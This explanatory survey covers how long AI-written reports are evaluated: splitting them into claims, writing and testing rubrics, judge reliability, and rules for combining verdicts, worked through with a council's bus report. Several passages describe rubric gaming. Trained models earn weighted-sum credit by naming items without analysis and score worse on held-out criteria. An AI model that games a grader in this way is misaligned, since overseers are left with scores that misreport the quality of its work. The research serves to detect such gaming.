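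*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to keep a claim's context without failing the whole claim over one wrong detail. One example is a sentence stating that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker, an older method, breaks this into triples of subject, relation and object, one of which records only that France has a population of 64.5 million. VeriScore, another older method, keeps the whole sentence as one claim, so a wrong year makes all of it fail. TriQua stores the population figure as a base triple and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker sees all three together but marks each separately, so a wrong year fails only one of them.

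Partial credit can be too generous, though. If the population figure were wrong but the date and the exclusion were right, the sentence would get two-thirds of the credit. In the bus report, a wrong cost with the right date would get half, although the date is useless without the cost.

Liu and colleagues tested the three methods on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that human annotators had scored. With their main model, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by .082 on average, compared with .085 for RefChecker and .090 for VeriScore. TriQua's advantage was small but held with all five models they tried. When they scored each claim as a whole instead of unit by unit, TriQua's average error rose to .092, which suggests that most of its advantage over VeriScore comes from partial credit. The human scores were based on atomic facts, which may favour a method that counts small units.

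### Claims that no longer say what the text said

A splitter rewrites text as it splits it, and a language model doing this may correct a mistake without being asked. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a text with a false statement about Lanny Flaherty's birth. If the splitter writes his correct date of birth instead, the checker confirms it, and the text gets credit for something it never said. Rewriting can also make a text lose credit. One splitter tested by Wanner and colleagues turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which a checker is unlikely to find in Wikipedia.

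Wanner and colleagues recommend first checking each claim against its original sentence and dropping any that the sentence doesn't support. When they did this, the FActScore usually rose, and it fell in only 4 of 84 comparisons, so some of the apparent errors had come from the splitter. But this filter can't restore a claim that the splitter left out, and leaving out a false claim raises the score with no sign that anything is missing.

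Huang's three measures cover more of these failures:

- **Completeness** is the probability, as estimated by a trained model, that the claims taken together cover everything in the original text.
- **Correctness** is the share of claims that the original text supports.
- **Semantic entropy** measures how little the claims overlap. A model groups claims that say the same thing, and the measure is −Σ *P* log *P*, where *P* is each group's share of the claims. Four distinct claims score log 4, and four versions of one claim score 0.

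A splitter that returned the text unchanged would score perfectly on completeness and correctness but 0 on semantic entropy, while one that invented unrelated claims would do well only on entropy. Huang therefore rewarded a small model for all three measures. The 0.78-billion-parameter model reached 99.0% on correctness and 93.7% on completeness. Qwen3-32B, a general model about forty times its size, reached 94.8% and 95.7%.

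Hand checks suggest that recent splitters rarely make serious errors. *VetScore* (2026), which covers long answers to veterinary questions, checked 120 segments and found problems in 11. In five of these the meaning had shifted slightly, and the overall effect on the score was small. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 others needed the surrounding text to make sense. A splitter doesn't have to be large to do well. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), annotators who didn't know which method had produced each split rated the splits from a specially trained model with 8 billion parameters about as complete as those from a general model with 405 billion.

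### How fine should the split be?

Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, compared several sizes of unit. They used a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and asked it whether news summaries were faithful to their articles. On six datasets its average accuracy, counting faithful and unfaithful summaries equally, was as follows:

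| Unit of the summary | Part of the article it was checked against | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | Whole article | 72.3% |
| Sentence | Single sentences | 75.1% |
| Sentence | Whole article | 76.4% |
| Smaller than a sentence | Single sentences | 71.4% |
| Smaller than a sentence | A few selected sentences | 73.3% |

In tests by Glover and colleagues, the best arrangement split the summary into sentences but left the article whole, up to 500 tokens (a few hundred words). Splitting the summary into units smaller than sentences didn't help. The best arrangement also varied by dataset, and on one dataset it changed when they measured agreement with graded human scores, so they concluded that no single level is best. Their checker was small by current standards, and some similar models did much worse with longer passages.

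Later work with stronger models also gives little support for very fine splits. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much. All seven checkers that Huang tried did slightly or clearly worse on claims split by the new model than on whole claims. Liu and colleagues also got their best results on short claims by not splitting them, although with their main model the difference was only 86.2 to 85.9 on a 100-point scale.

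Splitting a claim into pieces can lower a checker's accuracy, partly because these tests usually count a claim as true only if every piece passes. A checker that correctly passes 95% of true pieces would pass a true claim with four pieces only 81% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that some earlier studies reported gains from splitting and others reported losses.

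Two further findings may explain some of this disagreement. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped only when the checker received separate evidence for each piece. Repeating the same evidence for every piece didn't help and sometimes hurt. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the best piece size depends on the checker, and that FActScore's splits were not the best size for a small Llama model.

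All of these experiments test whether one claim or one short summary is true, whereas the council needs to know which figure in a long report is wrong. For that purpose, the evidence favours splitting the report into claims that each have their own source, such as the cost of the buses or last year's passenger numbers, but not splitting those claims further.

### When the sources disagree

FActScore assumes that sources don't contradict each other, as a city's finance and transit offices would if they gave different costs for the same buses. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and estimates the probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts with a probability of .5, and every passage from a reliable source starts at .99. A language model then judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and with how much confidence,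 and an algorithm combines these judgements.

In an example from FactReasoner, one passage supports a claim with probability .8 and another contradicts it with probability .9, giving the claim a probability of .32. A third passage contradicts the second, which weakens the case against the claim and raises its probability to .59, so FactReasoner counts it as supported.

On the 157 biographies, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, FactReasoner's precision figures differed from the human ones by .11 on average, compared with .16 for FActScore's method. The improvement came from checking each claim against the passages retrieved for all the claims, not only its own. When the researchers used only a claim's own passages, the error was .23. Settling conflicts between sources did not contribute, since a version that ignored the relations between passages did just as well. Most of those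 relations were simple agreement. On four other datasets without human labels, FactReasoner performed comparably to competing methods.

Checking every claim against every passage requires many comparisons. A biography in this test had about 31 claims with three passages for each, or about 93 passages in total, so the model may have to make up to 2,883 comparisons, while FActScore makes 31.

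## How is a rubric for a long report written and checked?

A rubric lists what the reader needs from a report, item by item, because checking the report's own claims can't reveal what it leaves out. The rubric's writer usually makes this list before any report exists, and the judge looks for each item in the finished document. But false claims on subjects outside the list can go unnoticed. The rubric's writer also has to work out in advance what a good report would contain, which takes more knowledge than checking claims someone else has already made.

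### One rubric for every report, or one for each

The council could write one rubric for every report it commissions, with items such as "explains what the report leaves out". Han and colleagues did this for DEER. Experts turned its subdimensions into 46 criteria and then into the 101 items. Some items cover whether a required component is present, and others how well the writer handled it. Judges apply the same items to reports on all 50 tasks, so scores are comparable across tasks.

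A generic item can't include facts specific to one task, such as the price of a bus, so it gives little help to a judge who doesn't know the subject. Han and colleagues therefore added guidance for each task. One specialist lists what an adequate report should contain, and a second from the same field reviews the list. With the 101 items alone, the judge models' average correlation with human experts was about the same as with broad dimensions (.64 against .66). Adding the guidance raised it to .73.

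Generic items also leave more to the judge's discretion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, had two judge models assess 989 AI-written financial reports. On specific checkpoints, such as whether a report names a company's competitors, the two agreed well, with a kappa of .71. On ten general rules about flawed arguments, the median kappa was .16. For a rule about qualifications in the sources, one judge flagged 341 cases and the other 25, with only eight in common. The general rules don't define words like "overstated", which probably explains much of the gap. Flaws were also rarer than missing content, and kappa tends to be low for rare events.

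Many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) therefore have a separate rubric for each task. HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) has one for each of its 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop HealthBench.

PaperBench (Starace and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research, arranges its criteria in a tree. The whole reproduction is at the top, and it branches into smaller and smaller tasks until a judge can answer yes or no for each one. In a tree for the bus report, "costs" might branch into buses, charging equipment and maintenance, and each of those into individual figures. PaperBench has 8,316 criteria for 20 tasks, or about 416 per task, according to *ProfBench* (2025).

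A rubric can also cover one kind of document. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, collected 1,050 examples of 11 kinds of professional writing in nine fields. Specialists wrote some of the rubrics, and others refine existing professional protocols. They range from 5 items for a description of a protein to 41 for a lawyer's statement of facts. The rubric for summaries of court cases, which took experts more than ten hours to create, includes the cause of action, its legal basis and the remedy sought. These items name what the summary must cover without giving the answer, which comes from a reference document by a human expert. Scoring takes three steps:

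1. A model goes through the expert's document and copies out the relevant content under each item, or writes "N/A" if there is none.
2. A model does the same for the AI-written document, which gives two filled-in checklists.
3. A judge model compares the two entries for each item.

Recall is the share of items for which the AI's entry contains everything in the expert's, and precision is the share for which the expert's entry contains everything in the AI's. The best of 11 models had an average F1 of only 26.8%. Yet the models wrote something relevant for more than 67% of the items, so a judge who only looked for the right topics would have scored them much higher.

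### Where the criteria come from

In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people wrote every criterion. One person drafted a research question and its criteria, a second reviewed the draft until both were satisfied, and a third made a final independent check. They wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 questions, with 20 to 43 for each. The team kept language models out of the drafting because a person who reviews a model's draft may stay too close to it. Some criteria cover things the question never mentions but an informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment.

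The benchmark took over 2,800 hours of human work, more than an hour per criterion. Sharma and colleagues call the writers experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or technology and skill in designing tasks. The writers chose subjects they knew but were not necessarily specialists.

Writing a rubric is quicker if you start from something an expert has already written. For *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) chose 132 open-access review articles and reports on subjects that an AI system could research online. A language model turned each one into a research task with criteria. Annotators then removed illogical and redundant criteria, and specialists spent over 400 hours refining the rest. The benchmark has 9,430 criteria, roughly 71 per task, so the specialists spent about two and a half minutes on each criterion.

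An article contains only what its author chose to discuss, and Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They sorted 3,079 Chinese financial reports into 99 types, such as analyses of oil and gas producers. For each type, language models identified the questions that recurred in the reports, and the team divided each question into required results and yes/no checkpoints. One oil and gas question is whether a company's advantage over its competitors can last. Its required results include a comparison with named competitors, and a report that gives only an industry average fails that part.

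A typical report covered 54% of the questions for its type. Three reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%. Wang and colleagues then rescored the AI systems using only the questions found in the one report behind each task. Scores rose by an average of 10.5 points out of 100, and the ranking of the ten systems changed considerably. The new ranking had a correlation of .60 with the ranking from all the questions, where 1 means the same order. Random sets with the same number of questions gave .81, so the smaller number of questions explains only part of the change.

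An AI system could therefore fail some of Li's criteria while making points that another expert would have made. Li's specialists removed criteria that weren't essential to the task, which should reduce the problem. Wang's questions have a weakness too, because a question that many analysts ask is not always important.

| Benchmark | What one rubric covers | Size | Source of the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
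| HealthBench | One conversation | 5,000 conversations | Physicians |
| PaperBench | One research paper | 8,316 criteria for 20 tasks | A tree of sub-tasks for each paper |
| Ruan and colleagues, ExpertLongBench | One kind of document | 5 to 41 items for each of 11 kinds | Specialists and existing protocols |
| Han and colleagues, DEER | Every report | 101 items for 50 tasks | 80 published standards |
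| Sharma and colleagues, ResearchRubrics | One question | 2,593 criteria for 101 questions | Three people per question |
| Li and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench II | One question | 9,430 criteria for 132 questions | One expert article per question |
| Wang and colleagues, RubricAtlas | One type of financial report | 8,160 checkpoints for 99 types | About 30 expert reports per type |

Scores on different rubrics don't mean the same thing. In Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), one system scores 79.83 on ResearchRubrics and 51.35 on DeepResearch Bench II, both out of 100. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and judge models, but DeepResearch Bench II's criteria are harder to meet because many require a particular fact or conclusion. Li and colleagues found that no system met half of them in late 2025. The top score has since reached 56.1% on a slightly smaller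 version, according to Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard.

### What makes a good criterion

A good criterion tests for one thing. If it tests for two and the report does only one of them, judges will disagree on the score.

A judge should also be able to decide whether a document meets a criterion using only the document and the criterion. Li and colleagues criticise a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets if it "briefly describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants", because a judge without medical knowledge could pass an answer that lists the wrong causes. They recommend putting the expected content in the criterion. For example, the judge would check whether a report blamed the loss of workers in small cities on a mismatch between workers and jobs, not just whether it gave reasons. A criterion about a number should include the number, with a margin of error only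 where the writer has to calculate it.

Two criteria should not cover the same point, because the report would then lose points twice for one mistake. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a management consultant with more than 15 years' experience reviewed the draft criteria to make sure they didn't overlap and together covered the quality of the work. Removing overlaps also saved the human judges some effort.

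The council's criterion "ridership data cited" breaks two of these rules. A report earns a yes if it "gives passenger numbers and names their source", which is two requirements. The criterion also doesn't say what the number should be, so a report could give a wrong figure, name a source and pass. A better version splits it in two:

- The report states that the city's diesel buses carried 2.1 million passengers in 2025.
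- The report names a source for its passenger figure.

A judge can now decide both without looking anything up, because the person who wrote the criteria has already consulted the city's records.

This doesn't work for "clear recommendation", since good reports can recommend different options. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark with about 20 criteria per task, roughly 40% of the criteria specify a number, event or document. For open-ended tasks such as recommendations, the criteria instead cover how thoroughly the report compares the options and whether its choice meets the user's constraints. The council could require the recommended option to fit its budget.

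Small changes in a rubric's wording affect the verdicts. Sharma and colleagues compared a judge model's verdicts with those of human experts, using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the agreement on each type of verdict. Adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by .01 to .04, but having a language model expand and reword the criteria lowered it by about .20. They attribute the fall to shifts in meaning and emphasis, so a longer criterion isn't necessarily clearer. Macro F1 was also about .20 higher with yes/no verdicts than when judges could answer "partially satisfied". Part of that difference is inevitable, because a third option gives judges another way to disagree.

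### How to test a rubric

Reviewers can catch vague or repeated criteria by reading them, but some faults show up only when a judge uses the rubric. Li and colleagues applied each draft rubric to the article it came from. If the article met fewer than 90% of the criteria for facts or for analysis, they assumed the model had invented some of the criteria and had it start again. For *LifeSearch*, experts looked for flaws in the rubrics of tasks with unusually low scores and tightened the rubrics of tasks that were too easy. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, checks some of the rubrics it uses to make training data by searching for each required fact in sources other than the original article. This avoids penalizing systems for omitting facts they could find only in that article.

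The council could also damage a good report on purpose and see whether the right verdicts change. Wang and colleagues did this with 30 reports. When they deleted the passages that answered one question, the average score for that question fell from .64 to .21 with one judge and from .57 to .19 with the other. Scores on unrelated questions barely moved. Adding 40% irrelevant text or repeating paragraphs made no detectable difference, although the test was too small to rule out effects smaller than about three points. The test also didn't include on-topic padding, which an AI system would be more likely to write.

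In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested criteria on a larger scale, using judges' verdicts to filter them. They collected ten AI systems' reports on each of 104 questions from users of a financial research service. Language models read the reports and proposed 14,450 criteria, and three judge models applied each criterion to all ten reports on its question. The first filter kept only the 3,687 criteria on which the three judges agreed for every report. The second removed criteria that every report met or every report failed, leaving 2,600, an average of 25 per question.

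To check the models' agreement against human judgment, Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts judge 4,052 of the same items. When the three models agreed, the analysts also agreed with one another 83% of the time. When both groups were unanimous, they gave the same verdict in 98.7% of cases. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct.

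The first filter is strict and probably discarded many criteria that judges nearly always agreed about. The judges were unanimous on about 85% of the items in the sample. If that rate applied to every report independently, only about 19% of criteria would pass on ten reports in a row, and 26% did. The filter may also favour simple requirements. When Luan and colleagues had a judge repeat its work, its verdicts changed on 10% of criteria about insight and 7% of those about following instructions. A rubric built this way could lose some of the criteria for good analysis, which is a form of construct under-representation.

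The second filter suits a benchmark, since a criterion that every system meets can't help rank them. It suits the council less well, because even if ten reports all got the cost of the buses right, the council would still want to check the eleventh. The criteria also came from the reports, so a point that all ten missed was unlikely to become a criterion.

### What the wording gives away

Of the 1,087 criteria that failed Luan's second filter, 1,056 were met by every report. Anyone who knew this could predict those verdicts without reading a report. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria alone, using about 43,000 criteria from HealthBench and 2,500 from ResearchRubrics. It did better than chance on both, with some scores above .8 on a scale where chance is about .5. Features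 of the wording that help predict a verdict in this way are called rubric artifacts.

A predictable verdict may still be right, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. More reports will probably mention air quality, for example, than give the exact number of passengers. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two tests in which a judge's verdict should change. In the first, a language model wrote one answer that met a HealthBench criterion and another that broke it. The judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer the same and changed the criterion to its opposite. The judge reversed its verdict 16.8% of the time on answers from one model and 32.2% on answers from another.

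These rates are alarming, but they come from one small judge model with 7 billion parameters. Another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, some of which may not have been true opposites. Bagaria and colleagues argue that the judge's limited ability isn't the cause, but testing a single judge can't establish that. The newer judges in Wang's deletion test did respond when the relevant text was deleted. The wording test is still an easy way to check a new rubric, because it identifies criteria whose verdicts hardly depend on the report.

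### How capable the judge needs to be

If a rubric spells out what to look for, a cheap model may be able to apply it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two of the less expensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. These six versions then graded all the answers three times.

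The choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Lin also measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the judges are interchangeable. It was .913 for the two cheapest judges and .813 for the two most expensive, which were their makers' top models. Where Lin knew the correct score, the judges were accurate, giving every blank answer zero and official answers 99% of the marks on average.

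Lin then took 12 of the questions and removed parts of the rubric, which in this study includes the official answer where the examiners published one. Removing only the criteria made no real difference, with a reliability of .888 against .880 for the full rubric. When the official answer was removed too, reliability fell to .628, scores rose by 7% of full marks, and judges that reasoned harder stayed closer to the original scores. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the judges mainly needed the answer. This supports Li's rule of putting the expected content into each criterion.

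The result probably applies to the council's cost and ridership criteria, which have correct answers. Wang's two judges were also inexpensive models, and they ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order, although one scored them eight points lower on average.

The result applies less clearly to the report's argument. Whatever guidance Lin's judges had, their scores for the six writers' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks. Lin had no human marks to show whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. Judging whether the bus report's recommendation follows from its evidence is more like marking an essay than marking a physics problem, so it is a poor place for the council to save money.

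## How do many verdicts become one score?

Once a judge has answered every criterion, someone still has to choose a rule for turning the answers into a score. That choice can decide which of two reports wins even when nobody disputes a single verdict. Suppose the council receives two bus reports, A and B, and gives each criterion points according to its importance:

| Criterion | Points | Report A | Report B |
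|---|---|---|---|
| Clear recommendation | 5 | yes | yes |
| Correct cost figure | 5 | no | yes |
| Ridership data cited | 3 | yes | no |
| Readable structure | 3 | yes | yes |
| Comparison with hybrid buses | 2 | yes | no |
| Air quality covered | 2 | yes | no |

Report A misses only the cost figure. Report B gets the cost right but leaves out half of what the council asked for.

### Adding up the verdicts

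The simplest rule scores a report by the share of criteria it meets. If *v* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and there are *n* criteria, the score is Σ*v* / *n*, where Σ means the sum over all criteria. Report A scores 5/6, or 83%, and report B scores 3/6, or 50%. Under this rule, air quality counts as much as the cost of the buses.

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compare 16 AI models on 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Removing 35% of its 12,920 criteria, including those that every model met or every model failed, widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%. Most of that growth is arithmetic, because the same differences are divided by a smaller number. Dropping 35% of the criteria would widen the gaps by 54% even if the dropped criteria had never separated any two models. A wider gap is therefore weak evidence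 that a rubric has become better at telling good work from bad.

Most rubrics with points use a weighted sum. If *w* is the number of points for a criterion, the score is

Σ*wv* / Σ*w*

Report A scores 15 out of 20 (75%) and report B scores 13 out of 20 (65%), so A wins. Anyone who uses this rule assumes that the points are independent, meaning that a report's points on one criterion don't depend on how it did on the others. They also assume that a strength can make up for a fault. Report A loses five points for getting the cost wrong but earns seven that B doesn't, for ridership, hybrids and air quality. With the other points unchanged, B would win only if the cost figure were worth more than seven.

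A weighted sum can reward strengths that take very little work to add. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how researchers edited an AI model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as it moved when they paraphrased an answer without changing its meaning.

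Many rubrics also take points away for faults. A fault has a negative *w*, its *v* is 1 if the fault is present, and only the positive points go into the denominator:

Σ*wv* / Σ(positive *w*), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Suppose the council adds a criterion worth −5 for citing a source that doesn't exist. If report A does this, its score falls to 10 out of 20. A report that covers hybrids, meets no other criterion and invents a source totals −3, which is raised to 0, the same score as a report that invents a source and covers nothing. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for scoring with rubrics, also handles rubrics that contain only penalties, by starting the score at 1 and lowering it in proportion to the penalty points incurred.

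Rewarding a report for avoiding the fault differs from penalizing the fault, because a blank report would earn the reward. If the council gave five points for "cites no invented sources", a blank report would score 5/25, or 20%. If it instead deducted five points for citing invented sources, a blank report would score 0.

A judge may also be unable to reach a verdict. Autorubric offers several ways to count the missing verdict. If the judge of report A couldn't find the city's passenger records, leaving out the ridership criterion would give 12/17, or 71%, while counting it as a failure would give 12/20, or 60%. The council should choose a method before scoring, since this difference is slightly larger than the gap between A and B.

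### Averages passed up a tree

PaperBench and some other benchmarks arrange their criteria in a tree. Each branch's score can then be the weighted average of the items directly beneath it, Σ*ws* / Σ*w*, where *s* is an item's score and *w* is its weight. Repeating this up the tree gives one score at the top.

For the bus report, the council might put the recommendation and the cost under "decision", the ridership, hybrid and air quality criteria under "evidence", and the structure criterion alone under "presentation". With equal weights at every level, report A scores (1/2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 83%, and report B scores (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 67%. Readable structure now accounts for a third of the total and the hybrid comparison for a ninth, although nobody decided that structure should count three times as much. If each branch is instead weighted by the combined points of its criteria, the tree gives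 the same result as the flat weighted sum. In a tree of averages, strengths can still offset faults, and the grouping only changes by how much.

A tree can also guide the judging, but this can make the judge miss faults. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, planted faults in good answers and asked two judge models to find exactly the criteria that each answer broke. In one version, the judge first picked the branches that looked faulty and then checked only the criteria inside them. For faults spread over several branches, one judge's success rate fell to 16.4%, from 23.9% when it checked each criterion separately, because it could not find faults in the branches it had skipped. The rate rose to 28.2% when the judge checked every criterion and was shown where each one sat in the tree.

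### Rules that limit what a strength can buy

A gate fails the whole document if it misses a critical criterion:

score = 0 if any critical criterion fails; otherwise Σ*wv* / Σ*w*

With a gate on the two five-point criteria, report A scores 0, the same as a blank page, and report B keeps its 65%, so B wins. The gate makes sense if the council will act on the report as it stands, since nothing else in the report makes up for a wrong cost. It makes less sense if the council can send the report back, because A needs one correction and B needs three additions.

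Gates also require a reliable judge, because wrong verdicts add up across gates as they do across the pieces of a split claim. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a report has met, and its mistakes are independent, ten gates will reject about 40% of the reports that should pass.

ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, applies the same idea to groups of criteria. A group earns its combined points *W* only if the document meets every criterion in it:

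Σ*Wg* / Σ*W*, where *g* is 1 if the whole group is met and 0 otherwise

With the three groups from the tree, report A gets 0 points for the decision, 7 for the evidence and 3 for the presentation, a total of 10. Report B gets 10, 0 and 3, a total of 13, and wins. A strength can no longer offset a fault in its own group, though it can still offset one in another. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels all the group's points if the answer meets a certain condition, such as delaying urgent care.

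A gentler approach is to discount the criteria that depend on a failed one. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that a weighted sum can reward an answer for its use of evidence when the facts it relies on are wrong. Their method, GEAR, links each criterion to the ones it depends on. If *p* is the judge's probability that a document meets a criterion, the adjusted probability is

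*q* = *p* × Π(*r* + (1 − *r*)λ)

Here *r* is the adjusted probability of each criterion that the one being scored depends on, Π multiplies the terms for these criteria together, and λ is the share of credit kept if such a criterion fails. Lv and colleagues set λ at .6 for a weak dependency, .2 for a strong one, and 0 where a criterion applies only if another holds. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat applies only to answers that give medical advice. The score is then the weighted sum with *q* in place of *v*.

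In the bus report, a recommendation depends on the cost of the buses. If the council treats this dependency as strong, report A's recommendation is worth one point instead of five, report A's total falls to 11, and B wins. If the council treats it as weak, the recommendation is worth three points and the two reports tie at 13.

Lv and colleagues tested their rule by using it to train two small language models, then scoring the models on medical, writing and legal tasks. One model averaged 66.4 after training with the plain weighted sum and 72.6 with GEAR. It averaged only 64.0 with hard gates, which gave a criterion no credit if any criterion it depended on failed, probably because a single wrong verdict by the judge could then remove credit the answer had earned. The result depends on a good map of the dependencies between criteria. Two annotators found 91.7% of a sample of 180 links valid,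 but they didn't check for missing links.

Lv and colleagues also tried writing the dependencies into the criteria and then adding up the points as usual, which gave about half of GEAR's improvement. This is the easiest option for the council, which could rewrite its first criterion as "recommends an option on the basis of the correct cost figure".

Pareto dominance avoids weights. One report dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Report A is ahead on ridership, hybrids and air quality, and report B is ahead on cost, so neither dominates. The method assumes only that meeting each criterion is better than not meeting it, but it often gives no answer. If verdicts were coin flips, one report would dominate the other in about a third of pairs with six criteria and in about one pair in 660 with 25 criteria. Dominance would be more common among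 real reports, because a report that is good in one way tends to be good in others. It is still a useful check before the council argues about points, because if one report dominates, no set of positive weights can put the other ahead.

### Where the weights come from

Someone usually chooses how much weight each criterion gets. In ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions that Rao and Callison-Burch use to test Autorubric, experienced AI researchers weighted each of 931 criteria from 1 for something nice to have to 3 for a core finding. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and assigned the labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. Four optional criteria can therefore outweigh an essential one, so an answer could miss the main point and still score well on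 a rubric with enough optional criteria.

Researchers can also use regression to find the weights that, applied to the verdicts, come closest to the marks people gave. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions. They had verdicts on each criterion and teaching assistants' marks, but not how many points each criterion was worth. The fitted weights were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the marks.

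The fit was probably this good because the teaching assistants had been adding up points all along, so the regression recovered a marking scheme that already existed. A council member who gives a report seven out of ten on general impression has no such scheme, so fitted weights would describe the member's habits only roughly, and estimating them would take many marked reports. If reports that cover hybrids nearly always cover air quality too, the regression cannot show which of the two the member cares about.

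Several experiments suggest that the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared a flat weighted sum with averages up a tree, each with two weighting schemes. With two judge models, the better answer got the higher score in 71.3% to 73.3% of pairs. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with and without the importance labels, and the model trained without them did slightly better on held-out medical questions (38.8% against 37.2%).

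Weights probably matter little in these tests because most pairs of answers aren't like A and B. If one answer meets most of the criteria the other meets, plus several more, nearly any weights will give it the higher score. Weights matter when each answer is strong where the other is weak, and an average over many pairs can hide those cases.

A criterion's assigned weight may also differ from its actual influence on the score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give graded scores, such as their confidence that the answer is yes. It defines a criterion's gain as its average score when a document actually meets it minus its average score when the document doesn't. The criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

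Suppose the council's judge gives correct cost figures .95 on average and wrong ones .05, but gives well-structured reports .70 and badly structured ones .50. The cost figure is worth five points and structure three. Getting the cost figure right therefore adds 4.5 points on average (5 × .90), while good structure adds 0.6 (3 × .20), so cost counts for more than seven times as much. Yes/no verdicts have the same problem, since a judge that often misjudges structure will say yes to good and bad structure at similar rates.

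Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the true answers, which a council would not have. On one dataset, the rescaled scores put 70.3% of answer groups in exactly the right order, down from 75.3%. This is partly because scaling up a criterion with a small gain also scales up its random error. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better. They defined the right order by the number of criteria each answer truly met, so the experiment doesn't show which weights readers would want.

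### Letting the judge combine the verdicts

A judge that applies the whole rubric at once also combines its verdicts into one score. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They tell the implicit judge how important each criterion is by giving it a label. The judge can then treat a wrong cost as fatal in one report and minor in another without a written rule.

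Researchers compared fixed weighted sums with letting the judge combine the criteria, using each as a training signal for a small language model in medicine and science. Letting the judge combine the criteria gave the strongest results overall, and they found that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". They still leave the choice to the user, since a weighted sum is easier to interpret.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar comparison in medicine with the wording of the criteria held constant. The researchers scored the trained models on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. A model trained on the weighted sum scored 26.0, one trained on groups of criteria that had to be met in full scored 34.9, and one trained on the judge's single score scored 36.7. The untrained model scored 54.1, so the second and third rules reduced the harm from training but did not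 remove it. In science, where the criteria ask for actual derivations, grouping the original criteria or letting the judge combine them recovered at most 3.2 points.

Separate verdicts help different judges reach the same result. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had three judge models from different companies rank the same 16 models. When each judge saw the checklist but gave one score from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most put only 7 models in the same position. When the judges gave a verdict on each criterion and the researchers computed the share met, the figure was 14. Removing faulty criteria raised it to 16, but the researchers had used the same judges and models to decide which criteria to remove, so 14 is the fairer figure. Most disagreements under the single score were about the order of models next to each other in the ranking.

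When a judge combines the verdicts into one score, nobody can recalculate it, which is the main drawback for the council. The council could ask for the combined score and keep the separate verdicts as a record.

### Rubrics written as programs

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) try to keep a judge's flexibility while making the rule explicit. In *ExecRubrics*, a language model translates a rubric into a short program, which then scores every answer without a judge. A program can contain conditions that a list of points can't express. In their example, when a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program switches to rules that reward alternatives to penicillin and penalise recommending amoxicillin, a related drug, without a warning. A program for the bus report could cap any report with a wrong cost at 8 points out of 20. Report A would then score 8, below B but above a blank page.

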